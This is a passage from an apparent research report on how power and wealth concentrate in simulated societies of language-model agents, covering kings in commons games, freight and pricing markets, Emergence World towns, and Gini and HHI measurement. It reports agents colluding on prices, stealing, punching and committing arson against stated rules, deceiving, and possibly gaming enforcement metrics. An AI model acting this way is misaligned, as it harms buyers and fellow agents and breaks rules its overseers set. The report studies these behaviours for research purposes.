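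Groups with a king, but not groups with a boss, earned significantly less than groups of equals. With so few groups, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of having a boss. The peasants also took significantly more than members of the equal groups, much as the o3 and o4-mini peasants took what they could before the king's turn.

People also behaved differently depending on who owned the resource at the start. In another version with the same possible payoffs, players began with private money and could pay it into a group fund that the king could take from. Measured on a comparable scale, kings took about $17.50 less than they did from the common pool. SovSim includes only the common-pool version, so its results may not hold for worlds where agents earn their own wealth and a ruler then taxes it.

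The comparison between human and model kings in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* contains an error that changes its conclusion. The paper reports that human kings took 18.16 dollars on average, which makes GPT-4o's king, with 17.40 in round one, the closest match. But Cox and colleagues plotted each choice as 30 minus the amount taken, so 18.16 is how far the kings went beyond 30, and they took about 48 dollars. That was roughly two-thirds of the 70 or so dollars the peasants had left them. In round one, the kings running on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 all took far less than 48 dollars, while those running on Llama 3.3 (60 dollars) and GPT-4o-mini (72.60) took more.

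Round 12 is arguably a better round to compare with the students' game than round one. The students played only once and nothing grew back, so a king earned about 8 cents more for each extra dollar he took and had no future earnings to lose. A king in SovSim is in that position only in round 12, when GPT-4o's king took about 75 dollars, well above the human average.

Repeated games with people are a better match. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) gave one player both better information and the ability to take what others had provided or left. This again reduced efficiency, and reduced it more when players drew on a common resource. The players who moved first also earned less than the powerful one in that version, but not in the version where they contributed their own money. Repeated human play therefore supports the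 direction of SovSim's main result, but not the size of the fall.

### Leaders, talk and other missing pieces

Peasants in SovSim can't talk, punish a king, form a coalition or remove him. Their only possible protest is to take more from the pool, which destroys it. Societies where peasants have better options might survive a greedy king for much longer.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents talk and gave the leader a different kind of power. Eight agents fished a shared lake for up to six cycles. The leader wrote the group's policy and was the only one to see what each agent had caught. It then reported the catches to the others and could misreport them. It had no extra fishing rights. Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed one, and others elected one of four candidates every cycle.

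Across the models and settings tested, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than leaderless ones. In the GPT-4o runs with prompts that encouraged honesty, leaderless groups lasted 1.9 cycles on average and groups with elected leaders lasted 4.5. The leader's persona made more difference than having an election. Groups lasted 5.8 cycles under a fixed leader whose persona prompt made it care about the group, but only 1.1 under a fixed competitive leader.

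It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from leadership, because leaderless groups contained only neutral personas, while groups with elections included four candidates, some of them altruists who caught very little. The competitive leader caught about 35 units a cycle from a lake that held at most 100, so its own fishing, rather than how it governed, may have ruined the group. A fair control would keep the same eight personas and remove only the leadership role.

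SovSim avoids this problem because its agents have no personality prompts. It also tests whether the word "king" caused the results, by calling the king Agent D and the peasants Agent A. GPT-4o-mini's societies still collapsed in all five runs, and GPT-4o's still survived in all five.

The number of runs is a weaker point because the main experiments used a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model always picks its most likely next word, so repeated runs can be near copies. In the king game, the societies running on Llama 3.3, Grok 4.1, Gemma 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash each earned the same total in all five runs, so those five runs provide little more information than one. At higher temperatures, GPT-4o's survival rate under a king dropped from 100% to 80%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero.

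All four agents in a SovSim society also run on the same base model, so a peasant that expects its king to behave badly is, in effect, predicting what its own model would do as king. Because societies don't mix models, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's restrained king would keep the pool from collapsing if it ruled o4-mini's pessimistic peasants.

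## Populating the society with one base model or several

The agents in a simulated society can all run on the same base model (a monoculture), as in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, or on different ones (a mixed population). Monocultures are easier to interpret, and a company creates one whenever it deploys many copies of the same agent. But copies resemble one another far more than people do, and this similarity can change who gains power.

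Agents with the same preferences tend to choose the same partner, which concentrates business on that partner. Agents with the same blind spots don't catch one another's errors, so an agent that spreads or exploits an error meets little resistance and gains influence. Copies of one model may also coordinate without communicating. This tends to lower concentration within the group, but it can make the group powerful at the expense of everyone outside it.

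A monoculture can also look equal simply because none of its agents are greedy. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), at least 92% of the agents on each of three models (Claude, Llama and Nova) belonged to one cooperative type. None of the 540 agents consistently took the maximum, even though 141 of them could stay solvent only through high extraction, which would have left no one else worse off. A society of such agents may stay equal under rules that would let a greedy member take over. Mixing these three models would not help much, because the same type dominates in all of them.

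### Fifty shippers and one favourite

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates 30 days of a freight market in which 50 language-model agents act as shippers and 20 simple programs act as carriers. Each day, every shipper has one load and ranks three carriers from a list that shows prices, ratings and capacities. The load goes to the highest-ranked carrier that still has room. If all three are full, the load stays behind and the shipper pays for the delay. Carriers raise their prices when demand exceeds their capacity and lower them when it falls short.

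On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. The agents had read similar lists and reached the same answer independently, without seeing one another's choices. Shippers running on GPT, Claude and Gemini shared a favourite when they faced the same carriers. In one run, that favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established firms.

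Much of this concentration then faded. Ezaki and colleagues tracked the share of recent first choices that went to the top three carriers, which would be about 18% if shippers chose at random. In the first five runs with GPT shippers and full lists, this share started at 79% on average and settled at 42%. Full carriers turned loads away, which gave work to their rivals, including newcomers without ratings. Popular carriers also became expensive. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the original favourite lost business more slowly but ended with a similar share, so the capacity limit seems to have caused most of the decline. Sellers of software or advice have no such limit, so a simulated market for either might stay concentrated.

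The correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their surplus. Demand spread out among the carriers while money moved from the shippers to the carriers as a group.

Concentration also depended on how many randomly selected carriers each shipper saw. With GPT shippers, the final top-three share stayed between 26% and 31% for lists of up to ten carriers, then rose to 40% with 15 and 43% with all 20. With Gemini shippers, it reached 51% with 20, while with Claude shippers it stayed between 25% and 31% at every length. When the favourite was on the list, the chance that an agent picked it fell from 57% with three carriers to 14% with 20, but longer lists overlap more, so more shippers saw the favourite. A designer who shows each agent only a few possible partners may therefore find little concentration in a population that would concentrate heavily if every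 agent saw them all.

Better ratings made no detectable difference to the final share, which averaged 46% with live customer ratings, 43% with ratings frozen at the start and 46% when shippers saw each carrier's true reliability. This is a narrow test because reliability had no effect on deliveries in the simulation.

The same comparison is a good reason to do more runs. None of the first five runs with live ratings ended above 45%, but at least one of the next five ended above 60%. The first five runs alone would not have shown that this market can settle on one favourite.

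Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better. It cut the final share to 29% and raised shipper surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. On the first day, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, was 0.11 instead of 0.31, roughly the difference between nine equal carriers and three. Remaining capacity changes during the day, so agents with identical preferences no longer see identical lists, and later agents can avoid a carrier that is filling up.

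Splitting the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini gave a final share of 41%, which was not distinguishable from the 46% baseline over five runs. A large effect would have been surprising, since all three models had the same favourite.

Shared preferences also make results depend on the model version. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites evidence that shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can substantially shift market shares. If a provider updates the model during a study, the richest seller may change for that reason alone.

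### Similarity by habit and by strategy

Copies of a model that favour the same option could still choose differently if each expected the others to pick the favourite. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. It distinguishes baseline similarity, how often agents agree when agreement is neither rewarded nor penalised, from strategic similarity, how they adjust their choices when it is.

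Sixteen models and 301 people were given twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to answer, some earned a reward for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen participant, and some earned a reward for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of these conditions, with no memory of earlier answers. The table gives the chance that two participants gave the same answer.

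| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for either | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The top row shows baseline similarity, and the changes from it are strategic. When asked for a positive number, the models chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when nothing depended on the choice and in 78.8% when matching was rewarded. When differing was rewarded, their choices became less alike, but were still much more alike than people's.

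Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, even when they need to differ. Suppose a model answers "Tokyo" 80% of the time and "Paris" 20%. Two copies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If one copy is replaced by a model that answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Tokyo" 20%, they agree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Mixing models helps only to the extent that their preferred answers differ, so adding another model that prefers "Tokyo" changes little. The other remedy is for the models to choose at random, which they do poorly by default. They did better when they first wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random.

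The term "monoculture" covers populations that behave very differently depending on the base model. When agents were rewarded for differing from one another, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time.

Similar choices among agents matter for power when the agents need separate jobs, niches or suppliers. If they all want the same scarce resource, turn order or luck determines who gets it. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents starting work on the same game gave their code branch the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

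Choosing the same thing is also different from working together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but she and Bob have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5.

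Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it did well with copies of itself. It did badly with GPT-5.2, which in one game took the light to mean a dog. GPT-5.2 did not benefit from knowing that it faced a copy of itself. Before it knew this, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases. Afterwards, it did so in about 5% and turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal was there. Ballestero and colleagues found that similar information had little effect on average in their simpler task. Whether copies can form a silent alliance therefore needs testing for each model and task.

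### Copies as competing sellers

Pricing games are the clearest case of copies gaining power as a group. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that they had all bought at the same price. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. When every seller charges the same price, their profits may be nearly equal, so a Gini coefficient computed over the sellers would be close to zero even while buyers were overpaying. A measure of the group's power therefore has to include the buyers or treat the sellers as a bloc.

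*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing models would break such cartels. Four sellers, who could not communicate, competed in a market for 200 periods. They ran on the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, in eleven combinations with 20 runs each. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel, the single-model markets reached 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. All-GPT markets earned no more than the competitive profit, because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

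Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with one seller of each model fell significantly below the single-model average. Mixing models did change how earnings were distributed. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price of the four, and the other sellers in its markets then priced a few cents below it.

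In Lee's market, a price difference can also strongly concentrate profit. If all four sellers charge the cartel price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. If one drops to 1.50 while the others hold, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08, so its share of the profit rises from 25% to 59%. A mixed population can therefore divide profit less equally among sellers than a monoculture does, and be no better for buyers.

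Differences in goals and information weaken collusion more reliably than a difference in model size. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran most of their markets on versions of DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers with long-term goals priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one seller's goal was only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. With a larger model paired with a smaller one, the markup was still 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

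The number of sellers also affected prices, which were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers but only 3% above it with five. A study that compares a monoculture with a mixed population should therefore keep the number of agents, their goals and their information the same in both.

### Five towns in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns in Emergence World that differed only in their base models, so we can compare monocultures with a mixed population in a much richer setting. Each agent started with 3 credits and constantly lost energy. Recharging cost credits, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant, so income depended partly on popularity. Agents could also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

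The results below come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general pattern held, but the numbers varied. A violation is a completed punch, theft or arson, and the violation rate is the percentage of all actions that were violations.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Violation rate | Votes | Gini of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
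| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | Few proposals, mostly approved | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | None | – |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | About 1.4% (237 violations) | Most of any town, about 55% in favour | 0.59 |

Two of the towns died out, in different ways. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back, and threats and thefts followed. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted on the proposals before them. They were mostly peaceful but all died too, so a low violation rate is evidently not enough to keep a society going.

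The mixed town had the highest Gini coefficient of the three towns with survivors, but that figure covers only three agents and needs a small-sample correction before any comparison. Its agents also voluntarily transferred the most credits, at 4.44 per agent per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude town and 1.40 in the Gemini town.

Votes may be a better measure of power than credits. In the Claude town, agents approved almost everything. If they did so no matter who wrote the proposal, then whoever writes the proposals sets the law, and an agent can gain influence by writing more of them. In the mixed town, agents disagreed much more, and a proposal needed 70% approval, so a minority could block one. Three of the laws the Claude town passed on its first day came from different agents, but Akkil and colleagues give no full breakdown by author, so we can't tell whether a few authors dominated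 either town. Agents in a town without violations aren't necessarily honest, since an audit confirmed more deception in the Claude town than in any other.

### What changed when the models met

The mixed town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Their violation rates differed from those in the single-model towns:

| Base model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
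|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The mixed town had 237 violations. It would have had roughly 385 if each model's agents had committed violations at the same rate per action as in the town populated only by that model. Most of the difference comes from Grok, whose agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions instead of about 105.

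Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour moves towards the norms of the agents around it. The three Claude violations fit this idea. Kade, the risk researcher, committed all three but had committed none in the Claude town. After Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

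But peer influence is only one possible reason for Grok's better behaviour in the mixed town. The Grok agents there were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini agents were the conflict mediator, whose persona prompt encourages physical confrontation, and the resource strategist, whose prompt suggests destabilising rivals. The comparison is therefore between Grok agents in three roles and Grok agents in all ten. Grok agents in the mixed town also had fewer partners likely to hit back, so fights may have ended sooner even if no agent had adopted a norm. A fairer test would compare Grok agents in the same three roles in both towns, over many runs.

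The base model doesn't fully explain the violations. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237, but the third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed only three. Its violation rate was 0.6%, compared with Flora's 7.8%. With one run, we can't tell whether the difference came from the agents' roles, an early quarrel or chance.

Survival also depended on which other models shared the town. No agents died in the all-Claude or all-Gemini towns. Five agents in the mixed town ran on one of these two models, and at least two of them died, since only three agents in that town survived. Averaging the results of the single-model towns would have overestimated both violence and survival in the mixed town.

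### Why mixed models can still share blind spots

Mixing base models may not make a society's agents more independent and so better at catching errors, though Emergence World might suggest that it does. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for failures that strike many agents at once because their models share a weakness. In its hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the system look confident. Different base models can also share weaknesses, because developers often use overlapping training data and similar training methods.

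Copies of one base model can share a blind spot before they communicate, and conversation can then make it worse. This differs from conformity, in which agents persuade one another to accept an error.

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had panels of agents review computer code, job applications or scientific papers for five rounds, showing them the state of the discussion after each round. In all three tasks, the agents' scores moved closer together, and the average score moved towards an end of the scale and changed less from one round to the next. The move towards the extremes was weak for job applications.

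The hiring experiment is the most directly relevant to power. The researchers instructed one of four evaluators to favour stereotypical candidates, then removed the instruction after two rounds. By then the bias had spread to the other evaluators, and it persisted after the instruction was gone. One agent therefore had a lasting influence on the panel's decisions without any holdings, and a measure that counts only current activity would miss that influence.

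Ganesh and colleagues then built panels from different models. In hiring, they ran each evaluator on a different model and gave the biased instruction to each position in turn, and the bias still spread. Mixed-model teams of programmers and reviewers still passed certain security flaws, and mixed-model panels of paper reviewers still drifted towards favouring some research fields over others.

These results are compatible with those from Emergence World because the two studies measure different things. Akkil and colleagues counted what agents chose to do, and models clearly differ in how readily they steal or punch. Ganesh and colleagues examined what agents failed to notice and how they revised their judgements, and models that act differently can still be alike in these ways. For example, if one model steals whenever it can and another never does, but both accept forged receipts, a town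 that mixes them would have less theft than a town with only the first model, but a forger could still cheat everyone in it.

The setting matters too. The panels in the homogenization study worked on one shared judgement and received the same update after each round, which pushes agents to converge. The residents of Emergence World had different roles and could pursue separate projects or quarrels. No one has tested whether a biased agent would be as influential there.

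### Choosing the population

The choice between one base model and several depends on what the society is meant to represent. Using one model is realistic for a company that runs hundreds of copies of one agent, provided that the agents' goals and information differ as they would in use. If the society represents an open market, it is better to mix models in roughly the proportions expected there.

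To find out why a model gains power, a researcher needs both single-model and mixed populations, and should rotate the models through the roles. With ten roles and four models, this takes four runs. The first run assigns the models to the roles in a repeating order, and each later run shifts the order by one place, so that every model holds every role once. Without this rotation, the effects of model and role remain confounded, as they are in Emergence World. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) raises the related problem that studies which don't control for the base model can't show whether a pattern belongs to one model, to language models in general or to a particular mix.

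Three full rotations make twelve mixed runs, enough for the minimum of nine pairs. Pairing each mixed run with one run of each of the four monocultures, from the same starting state, brings the total to 60 runs. If that is too expensive, using two models requires only 36 runs, with twelve mixed and twelve of each monoculture. That is a better use of the budget than running many combinations once each.

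Another useful test is to place a single agent from one model among copies of another. In the freight market, for example, a lone shipper with unusual preferences might do well because it avoids the queue for the option the other shippers prefer. If the agent does well as the only one of its model but not when the two models are evenly mixed, its advantage comes from being rare.

Before mixing models, researchers can run a quick test of whether mixing is likely to add much variety. They can put each of the main decisions in the world, such as whom to hire or vote for, to every model 50 times outside the simulation, then compare the rate of agreement among copies of one model with the rate among different models. If the two rates are nearly the same, the mixed population will probably behave much like a monoculture in those decisions. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of models that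 agreed more by default also agreed more when they had a reason to differ.

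## Measuring who holds the resources

The log of a finished run records what every agent owned at every step. Researchers usually reduce these holdings to an index, a single number for comparing towns or models. Every index discards some information, and the common ones differ in what they discard.

Two hypothetical towns each have five agents and 50 credits. Hilltop's agents hold 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 credits, and Riverside's hold 2, 2, 2, 22 and 22. If each credit carried one vote, Hilltop's richest agent could pass any motion alone, but neither of Riverside's two richest agents could.

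### Lorenz curve, Gini, top share and HHI

A Lorenz curve shows the combined share of resources that the poorest agents hold. It plots the running total of the agents' shares, adding one agent at a time from poorest to richest.

| Agents counted, from the poorest | Share held in Hilltop | Share held in Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 40% | 56% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

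If everyone held the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that line and the actual curve. It can also come straight from the log. With *n* agents, holdings sorted from the smallest (x₁) to the largest (xₙ), and a total of T:

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (nT) − (n + 1)/n

For Hilltop, the sum in brackets is 2 + 8 + 18 + 32 + 150 = 210, so the Gini is 420/250 − 6/5 = 0.48. Riverside's sum is also 210, so its Gini is 0.48 too.

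Two such different towns can have the same Gini coefficient because their Lorenz curves cross. Riverside's poorest three agents hold less than Hilltop's, but its poorest four hold more. If one of these five-agent towns had a curve entirely below the other's, no standard index would rank it as more equal. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the index.

The top share is the fraction of resources that the richest agent or group holds. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many agents it counts. Hilltop's richest agent has 60% of the credits and Riverside's has 44%, but the richest two agents hold 76% in Hilltop and 88% in Riverside, which reverses the ranking. Researchers should therefore choose the number of agents to count before they see the results.

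The HHI, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.408 for Hilltop and 0.392 for Riverside. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same HHI, which is about 2.5 for both towns. The HHI depends on population size as well as inequality. Five agents with equal shares have an HHI of 0.2 and ten have an HHI of 0.1, while the Gini is 0 for both groups.

The Gini and the HHI also respond differently to transfers of the same size. If the agent with 4 credits gives one to the agent with 6, Hilltop's Gini rises by 0.008. It rises by the same amount if the agent with 8 gives one to the agent with 30, because the change depends only on how many places apart the two agents are in the ranking. The change in the HHI depends on the gap between their holdings, so it rises by 0.002 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. The HHI is therefore better for detecting a leader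 pulling away, while the Gini is better for detecting changes among the other agents.

### Small populations

The Gini can approach 1 only in a large population. If one of *n* agents holds everything, the formula gives (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five agents and 0.67 for three. The usual correction multiplies the Gini by n/(n − 1), so that the maximum is 1 for any population size. This raises Hilltop's Gini from 0.48 to 0.60. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) credits the correction to Jasso, Deltas and Davidson. Deltas argued in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (2003) that the uncorrected index had often misled economists about trends in industries with few firms.

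The correction doesn't remove every bias. If a very few agents can become enormously rich, most small groups won't include one, so the observed Gini will usually be lower than the true one, as *Gini estimation under infinite variance* (2017) explains.

The uncorrected Gini accurately describes Hilltop, since the five agents are the whole town and not a sample from it. The correction matters when a researcher compares towns of different sizes or wants to know how unequal such towns tend to be.

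The correction is especially important for Emergence World, because the mixed town's Gini covers only its three survivors, while the Ginis for the Claude and Gemini towns each cover ten agents. The published values in the table come from Akkil and colleagues. The other values are calculated from these, assuming that the published ones use the uncorrected formula.

| Town | Agents counted | Gini | Corrected for size |
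|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.48 (published) | 0.53 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 (published) | 0.57 |
| Mixed, survivors only | 3 | 0.59 (published) | 0.89 |
| Mixed, with the seven dead at zero | 10 | 0.88 (calculated) | 0.97 |

The mixed town was far more unequal than the others, though the published figures make the difference look slight. With three agents, the Gini equals two-thirds of the gap between the richest agent's share and the poorest one's, so a Gini of 0.59 means that one survivor held roughly 90% of the survivors' credits.

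Akkil and colleagues warn that one agent's wealth can shift these figures a lot. They also treat a Gini above 0.60 as a sign of substantial concentration, which is a poor threshold for three agents, whose Gini can't exceed 0.67. The mixed town's Gini was just under the 0.60 threshold.

The Gini should include dead agents if the question is what happened to the original ten, and leave them out if it is about the society that remains. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (2026) keeps every starting agent in the Gini, including those that have lost everything. In Emergence World, giving dead agents a balance of zero is only an assumption, because residents could also vote to remove an agent, and an agent removed this way may have had credits left.

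Even with a couple of dozen agents, an estimate of the Gini coefficient is very uncertain. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) reports a Gini of about 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.72, for a live contest with 22 places.

### What to compare the index with

We need a baseline to judge whether a Gini of 0.48 is high or low. The simplest is an equal split, which has a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 1/n, but almost any process will produce higher values.

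Random exchange is a more demanding baseline. *A New Model for the Income Distribution* (2026) describes a family of models in which randomly chosen pairs of agents exchange money and the total stays fixed. In one simple version, the two agents pool their money and split it at a random point. After many exchanges among *n* agents, the Gini coefficient has the same distribution as the sum of *n* − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, divided by *n*. The average Gini is 0.40 for five agents and 0.45 for ten.

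With five agents, this process produces a Gini of 0.48 or more about a quarter of the time, so Hilltop's inequality could easily be due to luck. The same calculation gives a 37% chance of reaching the Claude town's Gini, 25% for the Gemini town's, and only about 3% for that of the mixed town's three survivors. This is a rough guide, because credits in Emergence World don't move by random splitting. Still, the Ginis of the ten-agent Claude and Gemini towns aren't evidence that any agent there was good at accumulating credits.

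The result depends on the rules of exchange. If agents save part of their money before each exchange, inequality falls. If the stake is a fraction of what the poorer agent owns, as in the coin bets described earlier, one agent ends up with nearly everything. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains this as a random walk whose steps shrink as an agent's wealth approaches zero, which makes it hard to recover. In *Wealth exchange under ceiling and flooring constraints* (2026), a higher floor on wealth lowered the Gini and a higher ceiling raised it. The best random baseline therefore keeps the world's rules and replaces each language model with a program that picks at random among the permitted actions.

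Another baseline runs the same models without contact between them. In the song-chart experiment of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, one population of each model chose songs without seeing which were popular, so each song's market share measured its own appeal. In other populations, agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and market shares differed significantly from this baseline for all 13 models. An equal split would be a poor baseline because any difference in appeal between the songs would look like herding.

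### The competitive outcome as a baseline

Economic theory can supply the expected concentration for a market. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the Nash equilibrium as its benchmark for measuring collusion between two language-model firms selling two products. One product cost a firm $40 a unit to make and the other $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 64% of the product it can make more cheaply, which gives an HHI of 0.54 (calculated from the study's figures). An equal split would give 0.50, so using that as the baseline would count an ordinary cost advantage as excess concentration.

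The study reports how far the HHI rose above the Nash level, as a fraction of that level. Over 90 runs per condition, the average excess was 0.49 with no rules (an HHI of about 0.80) and 0.42 when the prompt prohibited collusion (about 0.76). It was 0.18 when software monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions (about 0.63). The researchers rated 50% of the runs without rules as severe collusion, 44% of those with the prohibition and 5.6% of those with enforcement.

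The HHI had to be computed separately for each product because each firm dominated a different one. An HHI over the firms' total output could have stayed near 0.5 while each product came close to a monopoly.

The enforcement result is less conclusive than it looks because the software fined firms partly for high HHI and high specialisation, which are also the measures of success, and sent them notices to diversify. The firms clearly responded to the fines, but they may have learned to lower these measures more than to compete. Total profit fell from about 79,800 to 66,800, but the fines themselves reduced profits, so the drop is weaker evidence of competition.

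High concentration doesn't always mean high prices. In the earlier experiment that this study replicates, firms often settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This gives each product an HHI of 0.89, which counts as severe collusion on the study's scale. But total output is 85 units per product, compared with about 73 in the Nash equilibrium, which is the competitive benchmark, and the price is $57.50 instead of about $63.30.

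Firms can also exercise market power while the HHI falls. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) describes a simulated market of five GPT-4 firms whose equilibrium shares ranged from 35% down to 5%. In all three runs, the four larger firms produced less than in equilibrium and the smallest produced more. Average prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium level. If the larger firms each cut their output by 20% from equilibrium and the smallest doubled its own, the HHI would fall from 0.25 to 0.23 even though total output would drop by 14%. A study of market power should therefore report prices and total output along with the HHI.

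### Comparing shares with a target

Some researchers want to know whether agents get the share they deserve, which requires defining that share. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who repeatedly chose a language model to answer factual questions and came to prefer the models that answered correctly. Each model's target share was its score on the same questions divided by the sum of all the models' scores.

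The simulation ran for 100 steps with six models and another 100 after a seventh had joined. In one version the newcomer was Qwen3, the strongest model, and in the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, an average one. The table compares the reported HHI with two baselines calculated from the published targets. (Kim and colleagues report HHI on a scale up to 10,000, which uses percentages instead of fractions.)

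| Market | HHI with equal shares | HHI with target shares | Observed HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Qwen3 joined | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| After Qwen3 joined | 0.143 | 0.180 | 0.243 |
| Before DeepSeek V3.2 joined | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.318 |
| After DeepSeek V3.2 joined | 0.143 | 0.180 | 0.379 |

Before Qwen3 joined, the market was almost exactly as concentrated as the models' scores implied. Afterwards it was more concentrated, although a seventh competitor should have lowered the HHI. Without a matching run in which no new model joins, we can't conclude that Qwen3's arrival caused this, since users might have settled on favourites anyway.

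An HHI also can't show which agent has more than its target, so Kim and colleagues propose two further measures. One is the leader's share minus its target, and the other is the sum of the squared gaps between each model's share and its target. Both versions of the market ended with the same seven models, and Qwen3's target was 28.9% in each. Qwen3 took 36.0% of the questions as a newcomer and 57.8% when it had been there from the start. The squared gaps sum to about 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. A head start may therefore be worth as much as a large difference in quality, although with only ten users, some of the difference between the two results could be chance.

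The target is a value judgement. If users cared only about correct answers, they might all choose the best model every time. Its market share would then be 100%, far above its target, without any unfairness to the other models.

### Fixed and rotating elites

The Gini can stay steady while agents swap places, so persistence should be measured separately. Suppose Hilltop's five holdings rotate over five weeks, so that each agent has 30 credits one week, 8 another and so on. The Gini is 0.48 every week, but each agent averages 10 credits, so the Gini of the averages is 0. If no agent changed places, the Gini of the averages would be 0.48. Dividing the Gini of average holdings by the average weekly Gini gives a simple measure of persistence, which in Hilltop runs from 0 for complete rotation to 1 for a fixed order.

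A rank correlation is more common. It compares the order of agents at two times and equals 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. In Regmi and colleagues' town economy of 100 agents, the correlation with the starting order fell from 0.964 at two weeks to 0.832 at 12 weeks and 0.752 at 26 weeks, though the last figure comes from a single run. The 26-week figure is well above the earlier extrapolation of 0.62, so the order became more stable over time.

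The Gini doesn't measure whether the same agents stay rich. In the same runs, it fell only from 0.672 at two weeks to 0.654 at 12 weeks, while the proportion of agents that had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose from 21% to 45%. (Random reshuffling would move 80%.) Replacing the base model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini by 5.8% but raised movement between fifths by 62%.

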